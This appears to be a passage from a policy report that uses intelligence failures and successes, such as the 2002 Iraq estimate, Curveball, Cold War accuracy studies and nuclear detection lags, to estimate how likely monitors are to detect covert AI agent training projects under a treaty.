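Intercepted communications might not help. The heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips on the data center's internal network. The outside connection carries only occasional downloads and uploads, which an operator could easily disguise or cut off. Agent training may be especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which resembles serving customers.

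Photographs from inside the building settled the question in Syria, but photographs from inside a suspected AI site would show only racks of servers. If monitors obtained the training code or logs instead, they would have to prove that the files came from that site. Analysts in 2007 could tie the photographs to the building by matching a window and a duct, but files have no physical features to match. Monitors might be able to link the logs to the site by comparing their dates with changes in its power use, if anyone had measured it.

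Suppose an agency found an undeclared data center with 10,000 H100s. It might have high confidence that the building was a data center, moderate confidence that somebody was training a model there and low confidence that the model was an agent. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the data center alone would be a violation, because it is far above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If a rule banned only agents, a government would have the same problem Bush had, because its evidence would be weakest on whether the model was an agent.

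## Weighing ambiguous evidence: the 2002 estimate on Iraq

Bush's caution over al-Kibar came after a disastrous mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators then found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological weapons around the same time. The agencies had plenty of evidence, but most of it had an innocent explanation that they dismissed or never considered.

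### The estimate and the investigation

The main document is *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a National Intelligence Estimate of about 90 pages by the U.S. Intelligence Community. Senators requested it during the debate over military action, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. They had not produced a full joint assessment of Iraq's weapons since December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report.

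After the invasion, military and CIA teams searched separately for Iraqi weapons experts and made no progress. According to a CIA history, the US government replaced them in May 2003 with a single body, the Iraq Survey Group. The group published its main findings in September 2004.

| What the agencies judged in 2002 | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | High that it has them; the agencies admitted they knew little about the amount | No substantial stockpile and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
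| Iraq has biological weapons, and mobile plants to make more | High that it has them | Iraq destroyed its weapons in the early 1990s; no sign of mobile plants |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear program and will probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | The program ended in 1991, and Iraq's ability to revive it then decayed |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's 150-kilometer range limit | High | Correct |

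The public saw a more confident version of the estimate. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, while the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), released the same month, began "Iraq has continued".

Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the failure. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Its Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, traces the evidence piece by piece.

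### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy. They got samples when authorities seized a shipment overseas. The CIA thought the tubes were probably centrifuge rotors and called them "compelling evidence" that Iraq was enriching uranium again.

The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely casings for an 81-millimeter artillery rocket. They were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good rotors. They also had exactly the dimensions of the tubes in a rocket Iraq already made, and Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy. The department published the rocket's measurements in August 2001, more than a year before the estimate.

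The CIA relied instead on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who considered it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. The WMD Commission later learned that the center's two main rocket analysts had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, or how precisely manufacturers made the Italian rocket it was copied from and similar American ones. A CIA officer had suggested getting the Italian specifications, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

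The size of the order should also have raised doubts. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with rotors this small to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country trying to get the bomb had ever run.

The CIA had some evidence for its case. Iraq wanted the tubes made to tighter tolerances than its rockets seemed to need, and it had built centrifuges with aluminum rotors before. Even the Iraq Survey Group found it odd that, shortly before the war, the rocket factory was accepting cruder tubes made in Iraq while buyers still sought precise ones abroad. The group attributed this to inefficiency and to engineers who feared blame for inaccurate rockets.

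Every agency agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and the CIA emphasized this agreement when it briefed policymakers. But the tubes were evidence of a nuclear program only if Iraq was more likely to buy them for centrifuges than for rockets, and the agencies disagreed about that.

The Energy Department then weakened its own dissent. It rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing other purchases and reports about African uranium. One of its analysts told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. CIA and Pentagon analysts said they would not have reached this conclusion without the tubes. The estimate's phrase "most agencies" obscured how much the CIA and Pentagon analysts' case depended on evidence the Energy Department had rejected.

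### Curveball

Most of the evidence for biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001 he supplied Germany's intelligence service with almost 100 reports about germ-weapons factories on trucks. The Germans passed the reports to the Pentagon but would not let the Americans question him.

His story was detailed and technically plausible. It also explained why inspectors had never found such factories. The obvious alternative was that he had made it up, and several people raised the possibility before the war:

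- **May 2000:** An American who met Curveball for a medical check noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had said that he spoke none.
- **2001:** Two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took.
- **April 2002:** A second foreign service that received his reports said that parts of his behavior were typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.
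- **Autumn 2002:** A German representative told a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be inventing things.

Curveball's account conflicted with the satellite imagery, but analysts kept it, reasoning that the wall might have been a temporary structure put up to fool satellites. Five years later, analysts checked photographs of al-Kibar against a satellite image in much the same way, and the photographs matched.

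In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. The agency's biological weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed and that another source supported it, and the analyst prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell had not heard of these doubts when he cited the mobile factories in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. CIA officials still disagree about who warned whom.

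The estimate cited several sources for its claim about mobile factories. Besides Curveball, three sources had each supplied one report. One of them took back his story after the war. The Pentagon had labeled another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts kept using it.

The error also spread to chemical weapons. One senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity. Curveball changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The figure of up to 500 tons rested largely on gaps in Iraq's old accounts and on its production capacity.

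After the war, travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have been at one of the factories. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May.

### Uranium from Niger

A foreign intelligence service told the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium concentrate. Vice President Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss trade in 1999, and that he had assumed they meant uranium.

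In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that appeared to record the sale. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) quickly warned that they might be fake. The CIA did not examine them for months. When the IAEA received copies in early 2003, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. One gave the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but July 7 was a Friday that year.

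The claim had little influence on the estimate. The agencies left it out of their key judgements, and only the Energy Department used it to support its conclusion about the nuclear program. It became famous because Bush repeated it in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government.

Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence called the British version well-founded, because Britain had other reports that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to seek uranium. But the CIA had decided in June 2003 that without the forgeries there was too little evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had done so, and found that it had turned down an offer of uranium from a Ugandan businessman. The CIA's position fits the Survey Group's findings better, although the British reports remain secret.

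### The State Department's dissent

INR was the only agency to reject the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It accepted the Energy Department's analysis of the tubes and added that Iraq had made surprisingly little effort to keep the purchases secret. It called the African uranium reports "highly dubious". Because it saw no convincing evidence that a full program had begun, it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

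INR, the most skeptical agency, came closest to the truth but was still partly wrong. It believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities. It did not dissent on chemical or biological weapons, so it did not challenge the high-confidence judgements.

### Kamel's defection and the last inspections

Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then admitted to having made more than 30,000 liters of biological agent before the Gulf War. The agencies had estimated before the war that it had at most 1,000 liters.

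Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991. This was true, though his interview did not become public until early 2003. Because Iraq had lied until someone exposed it, analysts assumed that it was still lying. The CIA's review, *Misreading Intentions* (2006), which the National Security Archive (2012) got declassified, faults analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behavior from the viewpoint of a paranoid dictatorship. It also concludes that what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate (quoted in PJ Media, 2012).

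UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. They returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months, while the IAEA separately inspected nuclear sites. The UN inspectors found that one type of missile flew farther than allowed and began destroying it, but they found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA concluded that the aluminum tubes were probably for rockets. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

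American agencies barely changed their view. In February 2003 the CIA listed 21 biological agents that it thought Iraq could use. CIA analysts had already discounted unsuccessful searches by UNSCOM, the previous UN inspection team, in an earlier memorandum on the mobile factories, which said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

Even Iraq's attempts to comply looked suspicious. Powell's speech included an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to "nerve agents". Powell presented it as proof of a cover-up. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later Pentagon study, which concluded that this interpretation was wrong and resulted from preconceptions created by Saddam's record.

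### Four explanations

The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991. Kenneth Pollack, then one of the CIA's Persian Gulf military analysts, describes the mistake in an article posted by Brookings (2016). Many analysts remembered it and by 2002 feared another such surprise, and some effectively demanded proof that Iraq had *no* weapons. In twelve years the agencies did not produce a single paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons.

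Overcorrection cannot fully explain the 2002 estimate, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that before 2002 the agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programs, although they overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. As late as December 2000 they saw no major steps toward a new nuclear program. They had already had nine years to react to 1991, so something else must have changed their minds.

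Weak sources explain the change better. After Curveball's reports began in 2000, the agencies moved from saying that Iraq *could* have biological weapons to saying that it did. The aluminum tubes had a similar effect on the nuclear judgement from 2001. The CIA had no spies in Iraq reporting on these programs after 1998, so it had little to check a bad source against.

Iraq's behavior made the error easier to make. Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to think that he might still have weapons. Perhaps six or seven officials knew that he had halted the programs. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and some still didn't believe it when the war began. Saddam greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. Iraq's ambiguous behavior was a reason to suspect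 that it had weapons, but not to be highly confident that it did.

Political pressure is the most disputed explanation. The WMD Commission found that no analyst had changed a judgement because of it. The analysts it interviewed all agreed, though they may be poor judges of what influenced them. The timing supports the commission's finding, since Curveball's story and the CIA's view of the tubes both came before the push for war. However, the commission was not authorized to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and it acknowledged that the approach of war discouraged analysts from challenging the consensus. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that without a fuller investigation nobody could tell whether White House pressure had caused the problem.

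The new evidence from 2000 and 2001 probably did the most to change the estimate. The memory of 1991 explains why so few analysts tested that evidence properly. Pressure may have made it harder for analysts to back down.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure for the CIA, argued that better analysis would have lowered the agencies' confidence more than it would have changed their conclusion. This seems right for chemical and biological weapons, which even INR believed Iraq had. It is less convincing for the nuclear program, because INR and the Energy Department worked out the purpose of the tubes from evidence available at the time.

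A less confident estimate might not have prevented the war. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, disagrees with Jervis about how much blame intelligence deserves. It points out that the administration had begun its public campaign for war before the agencies wrote the estimate, and that Bush did not read the whole document at the time.

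### Scoring the case

The scores apply to the estimate of October 2002 and leave out missiles.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Wrong | The agencies reported active chemical, biological and nuclear programs that Iraq had ended |
| Purpose | Mostly wrong | They mistook rocket parts for centrifuge parts, though they were right that Saddam still wanted such weapons eventually |
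| Size | Wrong | They estimated 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent, and investigators found no substantial stock |
| Location | Wrong | They described mobile factories that did not exist |
| Timing | Wrong | They forecast a bomb by 2007 to 2009 from a program that had ended in 1991 |

Iraq in 2002 is therefore a false alarm, so it has no detection lag. INR's judgments would score better on the nuclear program, but not on the other programs.

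### The arithmetic of a false alarm

False alarms can happen without a lying source like Curveball. If real programs are rare, even a fairly good warning sign will usually have an innocent explanation.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a covert agent project. Monitors look for a sign that appears in 60 percent of countries that have a project and 10 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such countries, 50 would have a project and 950 would not.

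| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No project | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The sign appears in 125 countries, and 30 of them have a project, so seeing it raises the chance of a project from 5 to 24 percent. Although the sign is six times as common in countries with a project as in those without one, about three out of four sightings are false alarms. If monitors look for the sign and do not see it, the chance falls to 20 in 875, or about 2 percent.

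If finding a piece of evidence would raise the estimated probability of a weapons program, failing to find it must lower that probability. Analysts who treated evidence of Iraqi weapons as confirmation, and the absence of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well, broke this rule.

The agencies could reasonably have argued that failed searches should not change their estimate much. If analysts are 90 percent sure that a country has weapons, and inspectors would find them half the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the figure only to 82 percent. If inspectors would find them 80 percent of the time, it falls to 64 percent. Before the 2002 inspections, the agencies should have written down how likely they thought the inspectors were to find something. They would then have had to revise their estimate afterwards or explain why not.

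Counting one source several times can cause an even larger error. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance of a covert agent project from 24 to 65 percent, and a third would raise it to 92 percent. But three reports from one person count as only one sign, so an analyst who mistakes them for three sources will be 92 percent sure when the right figure is 24 percent. The phrase "multiple sources" encouraged readers to make roughly this mistake about Curveball.

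### An unexplained compound

Suppose a satellite shows a new compound with guards, a tall fence and its own power supply, in a country that has agreed not to develop autonomous agents. The government refuses to say what it is. If this happens in 60 percent of countries with a covert agent project and 10 percent of those without one, the chance of a project is now 24 percent. In a country without a project, the compound might be a military communications center, a data center for permitted AI systems or a site built for another secret purpose.

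Monitors who ask about individual buildings will get far more false alarms. If one of 1,000 large data centers houses a covert project and the same percentages apply, the sign will probably appear at about 100 innocent sites. A site with the sign then has only about a 0.6 percent chance of housing the project.

More evidence of the same kind might not help much. An analyst could add that the compound has thousands of AI chips and employs experienced researchers. These facts would make a covert agent project more feasible, but they would be just as true of a laboratory developing a permitted tool system. They resemble the agencies' agreement that the aluminum tubes *could* work in centrifuges.

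The most useful evidence would be something a permitted laboratory would rarely produce. That means training logs, the software that lets a model continue without a person's approval, or an insider's account of seeing the system do so.

Suppose monitors obtain a type of training record that they would find in half of real cases and 1 percent of innocent ones. The chance of a covert agent project would then rise from 24 percent to about 94 percent. Innocent explanations would still include authorized safety tests, in which researchers let a system act alone to see what it does.

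This calculation assumes the records are genuine. The Niger documents had the wrong day of the week, but a capable AI system could forge thousands of pages of consistent logs. An informant could also pick up plausible technical details from published research, as one CIA officer suspected Curveball of doing. Monitors would need outside checks, such as comparing the logs with power use, as suggested earlier, or using travel records to check whether the informant was in the country on the dates in question.

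## Counting how often the agencies have been right

The cases described so far are a poor basis for estimating a success rate, because most of them became famous after something had gone wrong. Commissions don't investigate correct reports that a country has no bomb. Several researchers have tried to avoid this bias by comparing large numbers of intelligence estimates with what historians later learned. American agencies were right about 80 or 90 percent of the time in these counts. But the scores mostly reflect how well analysts described countries they were already watching, which is a different skill from finding a program that nobody knew about.

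### Bollfrass's comparison of Cold War estimates

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass spent several years gathering Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programs from archives and through declassification requests. The Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others* summarizes the full study, which measured the accuracy of American, British, East German and several other European agencies, concentrating on their assessments of West Germany, China, India, Argentina and Pakistan. Bollfrass reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct "well over 90 percent of the time", while half of the estimates by continental European agencies were wrong.

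According to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (2021), Bollfrass compared each estimate on India and Argentina with what historians now know about the country's abilities and intentions. He included only complete analyses of how close the country was to having nuclear weapons, written on behalf of an agency or government body and given to senior leaders. National Intelligence Estimates and reports by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee qualified, but most day-to-day reporting did not.

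Some predictions are hard to score as right or wrong. In 1969 the British committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct. Later that year the committee promised policymakers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and more for a full-scale underground test. It added that India could prepare a simple demonstration in secret, which is roughly what happened in May 1974. Despite this caveat, Bollfrass considers the promise of warning unfounded.

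The study also found that agencies were less accurate about large and complex programs, and collecting more information did not seem to compensate. They were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. Selection may explain part of this, since a government with a secret to protect is less likely to accept strict inspections.

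Analysts also learned from the promises that governments refused to make. They saw India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sign that it might want a bomb. But they assumed that India would keep the promises it had made, so they did not expect it to use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

AI development has several of the features that were associated with poor estimates. The industry is large, complex and dual-use, and in most countries it depends on imported chips.

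### Miller's count of American predictions

Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) applies a more mechanical test to 199 American predictions about other countries' nuclear intentions, from estimates written between 1957 and 1966. A prediction counts as correct if it gave better than even odds to an event that happened, or worse than even odds to one that did not. By this rule, 78 percent were correct.

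The average hides a large change around 1960. The table converts the percentages in Miller's online appendix into counts.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 (49%) | 135 (87%) |
| Predicted a weapons effort that did not happen | 18 (42%) | 8 (5%) |
| Failed to predict one that did happen | 4 (9%) | 13 (8%) |

Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the 1950s analysts repeatedly expected countries such as Belgium, Canada and Italy to seek nuclear weapons, but they mostly stopped making such predictions in the 1960s. Miller thinks the analysts learned from their early failures. Better satellites are a less likely explanation, because the new Corona satellites concentrated on other countries.

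The agencies did not get better at avoiding misses. When a country sought nuclear weapons, they predicted it in 14 of 18 cases in the first period and 43 of 56 in the second, or a little over three-quarters both times. This figure overstates how good they were at finding weapons programs, because many of the predictions concern the same few countries. India alone accounts for 18 of the 199 predictions and China for 15.

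Miller also had to leave out 54 statements because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to score. If analysts used such words most often when they knew least, the remaining predictions were the easier ones.

### Whether the agencies err high or low

Bollfrass found that since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated nuclear programs ten times as often as they overestimated them. Other studies point the other way. *Weapons grade* (Koch, 2010) describes research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery on how American agencies judged the suspected bomb programs of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. The United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Bollfrass cites "Misestimation", a 2014 article by Montgomery and Adam Mount on these failures, as evidence of a tendency to overestimate,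 with some underestimates mixed in.

Much of the disagreement arises because Montgomery counted countries and Bollfrass counted estimates. If an agency wrote ten reports that underestimated Pakistan and one that overestimated Libya, counting estimates would give ten underestimates and one overestimate, while counting countries would give one of each.

The result also depends on the period. In Miller's data, false alarms outnumbered misses by 18 to 4 in the late 1950s, but misses outnumbered false alarms by 13 to 8 in the 1960s. The 1960s figures agree with Bollfrass on the direction of error after 1960, though the ratio is far below ten to one.

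An agency can also underestimate a country's weapons program at one time and overestimate it at another. American agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, then in 2002 reported one that did not exist. A researcher could count such a case as either error, depending on the year and question they pick.

The researchers also disagree about why agencies exaggerate. Montgomery blames policy, noting that American warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations got worse in the early 2000s. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, describes how analysts of Soviet forces sometimes leaned toward the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only waste money. Bollfrass found that only a minority of estimates about India and Argentina were clearly too high, and that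 some of those about India came from analysts who expected it to match China's bomb.

These findings are compatible if agencies tend to miss programs they aren't looking for and exaggerate those of countries they already fear. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be exposed to both errors. Each would suspect the other of racing, making exaggeration more likely, and both could miss a small project in a third country.

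### How a 90 percent score can hide missed programs

Abbot Smith, a CIA official who worked on National Intelligence Estimates, once tried to calculate their accuracy and gave up. He reckoned in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that about twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 separate judgements. He doubted that the agencies should be proud even if 95 percent of these were right, because most were "simply too easy".

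Easy judgements can hide failures. Suppose, for example, that an agency writes one report a year on each of 20 countries for ten years. Two have weapons programs that everybody knows about, and two have hidden programs that began before the first report. The agency finds one of the hidden programs after six years and never finds the other.

| Countries | Reports | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with no program | 160 | 160 |
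| 2 with a known program | 20 | 20 |
| 1 with a hidden program, found after six years | 10 | 4 |
| 1 with a hidden program, never found | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **184 (92%)** |

The agency is right 92 percent of the time, but it has found only one of the two hidden programs, and it found that one late. An agency that did no spying and reported "no program" for every country without a known program would have been right 90 percent of the time.

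If the second hidden program stays secret forever, a historian will count the ten reports that missed it as correct and give the agency an even higher score, 97 percent. The useful figure for judging whether agencies could find a covert agent project is how many of the hidden programs the agency found, which is one out of two.

Argentina was a similar case. In 1978 it began building a secret uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. A former official said that only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. British reports from 1979 and 1980 did not mention the plant, but Bollfrass judges them accurate about Argentina's intentions because they said it had no current weapons program but wanted to keep the option. That judgment of the reports is reasonable, even though the agency missed the plant.

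American agencies may have come closer to finding the plant at Pilcaniyeu before Argentina announced it in November 1983. In 1985 the CIA wrote that it had known about the plant since 1981, though its earlier assessments had not mentioned it. According to a former Argentine official, the American embassy's nuclear attaché asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and his hosts gave him a staged tour in which "everything was camouflaged".

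Agencies can also protect their accuracy by saying little. Bollfrass notes that West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, reported on India without much analysis and so gave itself few chances to be wrong. An agency that never predicts a covert program raises no false alarms, but it is of little use for enforcing a treaty.

### Dimona, North Korea and Iran

Israel built its nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, who say the United States discovered it in the last months of 1960. That was more than five years after Israel had secretly committed to the program and at least two years after excavation began. They think pressure on the French and Norwegian suppliers might have ended the project if the United States had found it a year or two earlier.

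Other services did worse. In 1985 the BND was still telling a German minister that it had no proof of Israeli nuclear weapons, and East German spies depended heavily on information from the West German government. By Miller's rule, however, nine of eleven American predictions about Israel from 1957 to 1966 were correct. American analysts were right about Israel's intentions in most of their reports but still found its reactor years late.

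Judgments about whether the agencies were right can change, as they did with North Korea. In 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. By 2010 Montgomery thought the accusation looked dubious, since some experts said centrifuges from Pakistan did not prove that North Korea had a developed enrichment program. Later that year North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a complex that satellites had been watching for decades. American agencies had been right to suspect a program, though the display did not prove that they had been right about its progress in 2002.

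Intelligence agencies helped to expose several secret sites in Iran. Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that their tips led the IAEA to Iran's first two undeclared facilities. An Iranian dissident group usually gets the credit, but some analysts argue that American intelligence told the IAEA first. Iran later reported another enrichment plant, Fordow, shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because Iran had learned that their agencies knew about the plant.

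Iran is also the current test of whether agencies can track something small. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and more strikes followed in 2026. Before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The uranium is stored as a gas in cylinders that fit in a truck. After the strikes, inspectors could not verify where it was, and Murphy reported in 2026 that the IAEA had made no progress in Iran.

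Foreign agencies may know more than they have said. But the inspectors had measured the material before they lost sight of it, an advantage they would not have against an unknown project.

### Programs that nobody has found

Baker's review of arms control can be used to count hidden facilities rather than reports. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA's ordinary inspections missed. Foreign intelligence agencies found out about the work in Iran, Libya and Syria while it was still under way, but they missed most of the work in Iraq until after the 1991 war.

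Three out of four is a better guide to finding hidden programs than Bollfrass's 90 percent, but four cases are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. They are not a random sample, because the list cannot include a program that nobody ever found.

Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programs have stayed secret. A government that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, because it is meant to deter enemies or bring prestige. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. New leaders or changed incentives can also lead a state to reveal old secrets, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

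Both arguments are weaker for programs that failed or stopped early. A government that spent five years on centrifuges and gave up has no bomb to show off and may stay silent to avoid embarrassment. Such programs would be less dangerous, but each one that stayed hidden would still lower the true detection rate.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) helps explain why a nuclear program could stay hidden. It argues from the history of centrifuges in twenty countries that nearly any state could now build basic ones without foreign help or controlled imports. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the article's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians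 could build it, whereas the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people.

American officials have long known about this problem. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report in which Union Carbide, a government contractor, concluded that building a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult".

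Remote sensors would probably be little help against such a plant. Kemp told MIT News that plutonium production is easier to detect because reactors give off a lot of heat. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), a review of methods that look for traces in the environment, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system. It predicted that countermeasures would limit these methods in the long run. An agency would more likely need a technician to disclose the plant or a suspicious purchase to reveal it, and Kemp argues in part that the purchases need not look suspicious.

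This shows that a small plant would be hard to find, but it doesn't show that any state has hidden one. The centrifuge programs that agencies are known to have found late, such as Iraq's and Iran's, took many years and a good deal of foreign help. Libya found that building a few dozen good centrifuges is easier than running thousands reliably.

A small AI cluster resembles Kemp's plant in its outward signs. A data center with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, which a large diesel generator can supply, and fits in an ordinary building.

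Baker's reasons for thinking that most secrets come out also apply less well to AI. A government can benefit from a secret AI agent without revealing that it exists, by using it to write software, do research or break into computers. Announcing the agent would mean admitting to a violation. A change of government could still expose the project, but perhaps only after the staff had deleted the model and put the chips to other uses. Historians could therefore have even more trouble counting the AI projects that agencies missed than they have had counting missed nuclear programs.

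### The five main cases compared

The table at the end of this section lists the scores for the five main cases. Agencies at least suspected each of the four real programs before the event that revealed it, but they never got the size fully right. In both successes they had inside evidence, from human sources in Khan's network and from photographs taken inside the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar. Before those photographs arrived, al-Kibar would have scored much like a missed program.

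The agencies found two of the four real programs in time, but we can't conclude that they find half of all hidden programs, since these cases are famous partly because they ended in war, defection or public disclosure. The table is more useful for showing which questions agencies tend to get wrong. Whether a program exists is usually the easiest question, but analysts often misjudge size and timing even when they know roughly what a government wants.

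| Question | Iraq before 1991 | Biopreparat, 1989 | Libya, 2003 | Al-Kibar, September 2007 | Iraq, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Partly right | Right from 1980 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Purpose | Right | Mostly wrong | Right | Probably right, with low confidence | Mostly wrong |
| Size | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Location | Mostly wrong | Partly right | Unclear | Right for the reactor | Wrong |
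| Timing | Wrong | Wrong | In time to act, though the forecast date for a bomb was too early | Right, but only just | Wrong |
| Result | Missed program | Missed program | Found | Found | False alarm |
| Detection lag | More than 9 years | About 15 years | About 5 years | About 6 years | None |

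## Turning the record into a forecast for AI agent projects

Foreign governments eventually learned of all four real programs among the main cases, but that hit rate doesn't show how quickly they did. A covert agent project might finish its work in a year or two, so monitors need to know the chance of finding it in that time. If AI projects were as hard to find as past weapons programs, the detection lags imply that agencies would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of identifying one in its first year.

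### The four lags

| Program | Start | Detection | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 1974, when Soviet leaders finished setting it up | October 1989, when Pasechnik defected | About 15 years |
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | Around the beginning of 1982 | Mid-1991, when a defector and inspectors exposed it | More than 9 years |
| Al-Kibar | 2001, when construction began | Spring 2007, when the United States got the photographs | About 6 years |
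| Libya | 1995, when Libya revived its program | 2000, when British and American agencies understood the shipments | About 5 years |

The mean is just under nine years, but each lag depends on a choice of dates. Biopreparat's lag would be about 18 years if counted from the 1971 decision to expand the Soviet program, or six if the American judgement of 1980 counted as detection. Al-Kibar's would be about 10 years from the first probable cooperation with North Korea, and Libya's about 15 from the mid-1980s. The mean rises to about 13 years with the longest of these lags and falls to about six and a half with the shortest.

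### From a lag to a probability

The simplest way to turn a mean lag into a probability is to assume that a project runs the same risk of discovery at every moment. If the mean lag is L years, that risk is 1/L per year. Over a thousandth of a year, the project stays hidden with probability 1 − 0.001/L. Multiplying these small survival chances together over t years gives very nearly exp(−t/L), so the chance of discovery within t years is:

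P = 1 − exp(−t/L)

If L is nine years, agencies would find 11 percent of projects within one year, 20 percent within two and 43 percent within five. They would find half within about six years, while one project in twenty would stay hidden for 27 years or more. They would have a 3 percent chance of discovering a single 100-day training run.

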